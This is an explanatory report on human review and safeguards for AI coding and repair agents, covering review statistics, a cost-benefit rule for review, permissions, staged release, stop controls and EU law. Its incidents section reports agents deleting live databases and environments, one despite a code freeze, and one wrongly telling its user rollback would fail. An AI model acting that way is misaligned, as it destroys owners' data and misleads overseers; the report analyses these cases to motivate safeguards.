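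Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI launched with Trail of Bits in June 2026 to help open-source projects, includes human review at two points. Engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). They also help to write the patches, and maintainers decide which ones to deploy. In the first week, the engineers opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 patches (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*). Some of the patches added tests or features rather than fixing vulnerabilities.

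Other open-source projects often merge agents' changes without human review. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, found no human reviewer for 44.3% of merged agent pull requests in larger public repositories. The sample was only 230, so the true share could plausibly be from 38% to 51%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for much of the gap.

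### The case for less review

The main argument for less review is that agents now produce work faster than people can read it. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched findings is one example. Trail of Bits concludes from Patch the Planet that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that most of the effort goes into confirming and fixing them. While a correct patch waits for review, the software stays vulnerable and attackers may find the same flaw.

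*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm that reduced human review. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The table compares either early 2025 or the months around the order with the end of the study period.

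| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests with only an AI review. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers also found that developers were not significantly more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

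This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against hidden faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it. If a patch left the archive service open to the encoded attack, uploads would still work normally and nobody would have a reason to revert it. The study did not count security flaws or outages.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes removed old bugs or bugs in the new AI-written code. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, though their share of all pull requests did not rise. A company with a fixed number of people to handle failures may care more about the number of reverts than their share.

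The firm also had unusually good conditions, including unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. It reduced human review but did not remove it, so the study cannot show what would happen without human review.

### When a review is worth its cost

A team can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Suppose that:

- *p* is the chance that a patch is bad
- *c* is the share of bad patches that a reviewer catches
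- *H* is the harm that a bad patch does if it goes live
- *R* is the cost of the review
- *D* is the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected harm is *pH*. With review, the bad patches that the reviewer misses still cause harm of *p*(1 − *c*)*H*, and the team also pays *R* + *D*. Review is therefore worthwhile when:

*p* · *c* · *H* > *R* + *D*

Suppose reviewing a patch costs $150, including the cost of the delay. If 20% of patches are bad, reviewers catch 70% of those, and each bad patch that goes live costs $5,000, a review saves 0.2 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $700 on average, so the team should review the patch. If only 1% of patches are bad and each one that goes live costs $1,000, a review saves only $7 on average, so the team should merge without one.

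Rearranging the formula gives the failure rate above which review pays, (*R* + *D*) / (*cH*). With the same $150 cost and 70% catch rate:

| Harm from a bad patch | Review pays if more than this share of patches is bad |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 21% |
| $5,000 | 4.3% |
| $100,000 | 0.2% |

In recent tests, about one in five security patches that passed automatic checks was still wrong. At that rate, merging without review makes sense only where a mistake would do little harm. Removing a dead feature flag might qualify, because the task is simple and the agent rarely gets it wrong, but a change to the archive service's folder check would not.

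The catch rate matters as much as the failure rate. In the firm that He and colleagues studied, most of the extra review work consisted of approvals without a comment. A reviewer may read a patch carefully and approve it without comment, but if a hurried reviewer catches only 10% of bad patches, the $700 saving falls to $100, less than the review costs. A rule that every patch needs an approval can waste money without making the software much safer. The team would do better to let the safest patches through without approval and read the others carefully.

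The cost of delay can also change the decision. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw at a cost of $2,000 a day, waiting a day for a review that saves $700 is a mistake. The team could merge the patch immediately and have someone read it the next day, or turn off archive uploads until the review is finished, if users can manage without them. Delaying a patch that doesn't work costs nothing, because the system would have remained exposed anyway, so a team should not assume that every waiting patch would work.

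The rule has weaknesses. A team rarely knows *p* without checking a random sample of merged patches. An average value for *H* can hide a small chance of a disaster that would close the company. The rule also treats each patch separately, but an agent might make the same mistake in hundreds of them before anyone notices. And none of these numbers helps if the agent can change the live system without a pull request.

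### Three incidents on live systems

The best-known accidents involved agents that had direct access to live systems. None of these agents ran a complete repair loop, but a repair agent with the same access could do the same damage.

#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which instructed the agent to change nothing but did not remove its access to the database.

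The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the mistake. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses one database and the editor another, so later development work does not directly change live data.

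#### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh's summary of the report for Reuters.

Amazon disputes the explanation and says the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It says any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The company also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools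 a coincidence.

Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly configured role can permit it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that a person would have chosen to. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which would help with either problem.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

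PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, stored its data with the hosting company Railway. A coding agent found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to delete the production database, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the token was created for managing web domains but allowed any operation, and that the deletion took about nine seconds. He also said that the backups were on the same storage volume and were deleted with it.

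Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion. However, agents tend to use the programming interface (API), as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog, and deletions through the API took effect immediately. Earlier that month, in the Railway support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume, and an employee had replied that deletion through the API was permanent.

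Railway recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour window to the API (Tom's Hardware). The safeguard had previously covered only deletions made through the website. A company that gives agents access to its systems therefore needs to check every way to trigger a destructive action, including those that people seldom use.

### Narrow permissions

Instructions such as "do not touch production" reduce risk only if the agent follows them. A permission works regardless, because the system refuses the action. The repair agent for the archive service might have these limits:

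- It can read the source code and write to its own branches, but it cannot merge into the main version.
- It runs tests on a separate machine with invented data and no production passwords or tokens.
- It cannot edit the final tests, the deployment settings or its own permissions.
- Its credentials expire when the task ends.

The second limit has to cover everything on the machine. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use, so limits on its official credentials would not have been enough.

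What an agent can change also depends on its tools. A general command line allows almost anything, while a tool that restarts one named service can do little else. Du and colleagues recommend such specific tools for scientific instruments, with built-in safety limits. They also restrict agents to approved classes of command and limit how often agents can issue commands, because an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before a person reacts.

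The layer that routes traffic between online services can both show how requests flow and redirect them, so Zhao and colleagues argue for separating read and write access. An agent that only diagnoses failures would get read access. Even read access needs limits, because it can be dangerous if the agent can see customers' data and also send messages to the outside world.

An agent with narrow permissions may be unable to reproduce a failure that occurs only with live data. The team can give it a copy of the data with personal details removed, or let it ask a person to run a specific command. Permissions also don't ensure that an allowed change is correct, so an agent with permission to edit the folder check can still get the check wrong.

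### Staged release and automatic rollback

A staged release limits how many users a bad patch can reach. The new version might handle 1% of uploads at first, then 10%, then all of them, while a monitor compares it with the old version at each stage. If the new version does worse by more than a set margin, automatic rollback sends all traffic back to the old one.

Suppose the archive service receives 100,000 uploads a day and a patch causes 1% of the uploads handled by the new version to fail. At the 1% stage, the new version handles about 42 uploads an hour. It would need to handle about 300, which takes seven hours, for a 95% chance of at least one failure caused by the patch. By then the patch would have caused about three failures, compared with 300 if everyone had received it at once. Telling these failures apart from ordinary ones would take longer, so a small service may need a larger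 first stage.

Releasing a patch in stages works much less well for security fixes. A patch that stops only the plain "../" attack causes no extra errors, so it would pass every stage unless somebody tried the encoded attack during the release. The delay between stages also leaves most users on the vulnerable version for longer. For an urgent security fix, a team might shorten the stages and accept a higher risk of breaking something.

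Rollback works only if the old version can still run. If the new version converts stored records to a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. It is safer to add the new format alongside the old one, keep the old one up to date until the release has proved reliable, and then delete the old format in a separate change with its own approval. Rolling back a security patch also brings back the flaw, so the system should then alert a person or block the affected feature.

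Rolling back to the old version does not always end the failure. In the payment service whose cache grew without limit, requests could still be waiting in queues after the rollback. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues have returned to an acceptable state.

Some damage remains whatever version is running:

- Deleted data is gone unless a separate copy exists.
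- Leaked data stays leaked. A team can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot make someone forget a customer's medical history.
- Payments and emails have already left the system, and correcting them requires new actions.
- An attacker who used a flaw may have installed another way in, which a later patch will not close.

Teams can make some of these actions reversible. A system can hide deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, as Railway now does, and hold outgoing payments in a queue. Backups need to be kept in a different place, under credentials the agent does not have, and someone should regularly test restoring them. Leaks have no equivalent safeguard, so preventing them depends on limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data.

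### Logs and stop controls

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know what the agent did. Du and colleagues recommend keeping a searchable record of every tool call, with its inputs and result. The agent should not be able to edit these records. If one of its patches turns out to be bad, the team can use the records to find other patches from the same version of the agent and check them for the same mistake.

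The records should also show who approved each action. Du and colleagues warn against treating an agent's plan, or its memory of an earlier approval, as permission to act. For actions that cannot be undone, they want an operator to confirm the specific call before it runs. This is a stronger safeguard than a general approval at the start of a task, because a task can lead to actions nobody expected.

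Stop controls end an agent's work when something is wrong. Some are automatic, such as limits on time, spending and attempts. One user who complained that Cursor's agent had stopped partway through a pull request was told that it had reached a cap on repeated fixes (dtr00, *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*).

People also need a way to stop the agent. Cancelling its credentials is more dependable than asking it to stop, because a process that keeps running without them can do little harm. But an abrupt stop can leave a job half finished, with some records converted and others not, so each step should either finish completely or undo itself. A stop control is also too slow for some accidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

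### What EU law requires

EU law does not generally require a person to read each patch. The duties depend on what the software does and who supplies it.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that companies supply commercially in the EU. It generally covers an online service only if a product needs that service to work. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly, and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. An automated loop could do much of this work, but the manufacturer would remain responsible for the result.

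The Act's reporting requirements have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A successful repair does not cancel the duty to report, so a repair loop that detects an attack and patches the flaw overnight must also alert someone.

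The Act may add to the pressure on open-source maintainers. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Volunteers who develop software outside a commercial activity have no duty to fix reported flaws.

A different law, the AI Act, covers human oversight. It requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that people can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure.

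The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary coding agents, but it does include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that only patches security flaws would probably fall outside this category, even at a power company. If the agent also kept the power supply within safe limits, it could count as high-risk, and the company would then need someone able to overrule the agent.
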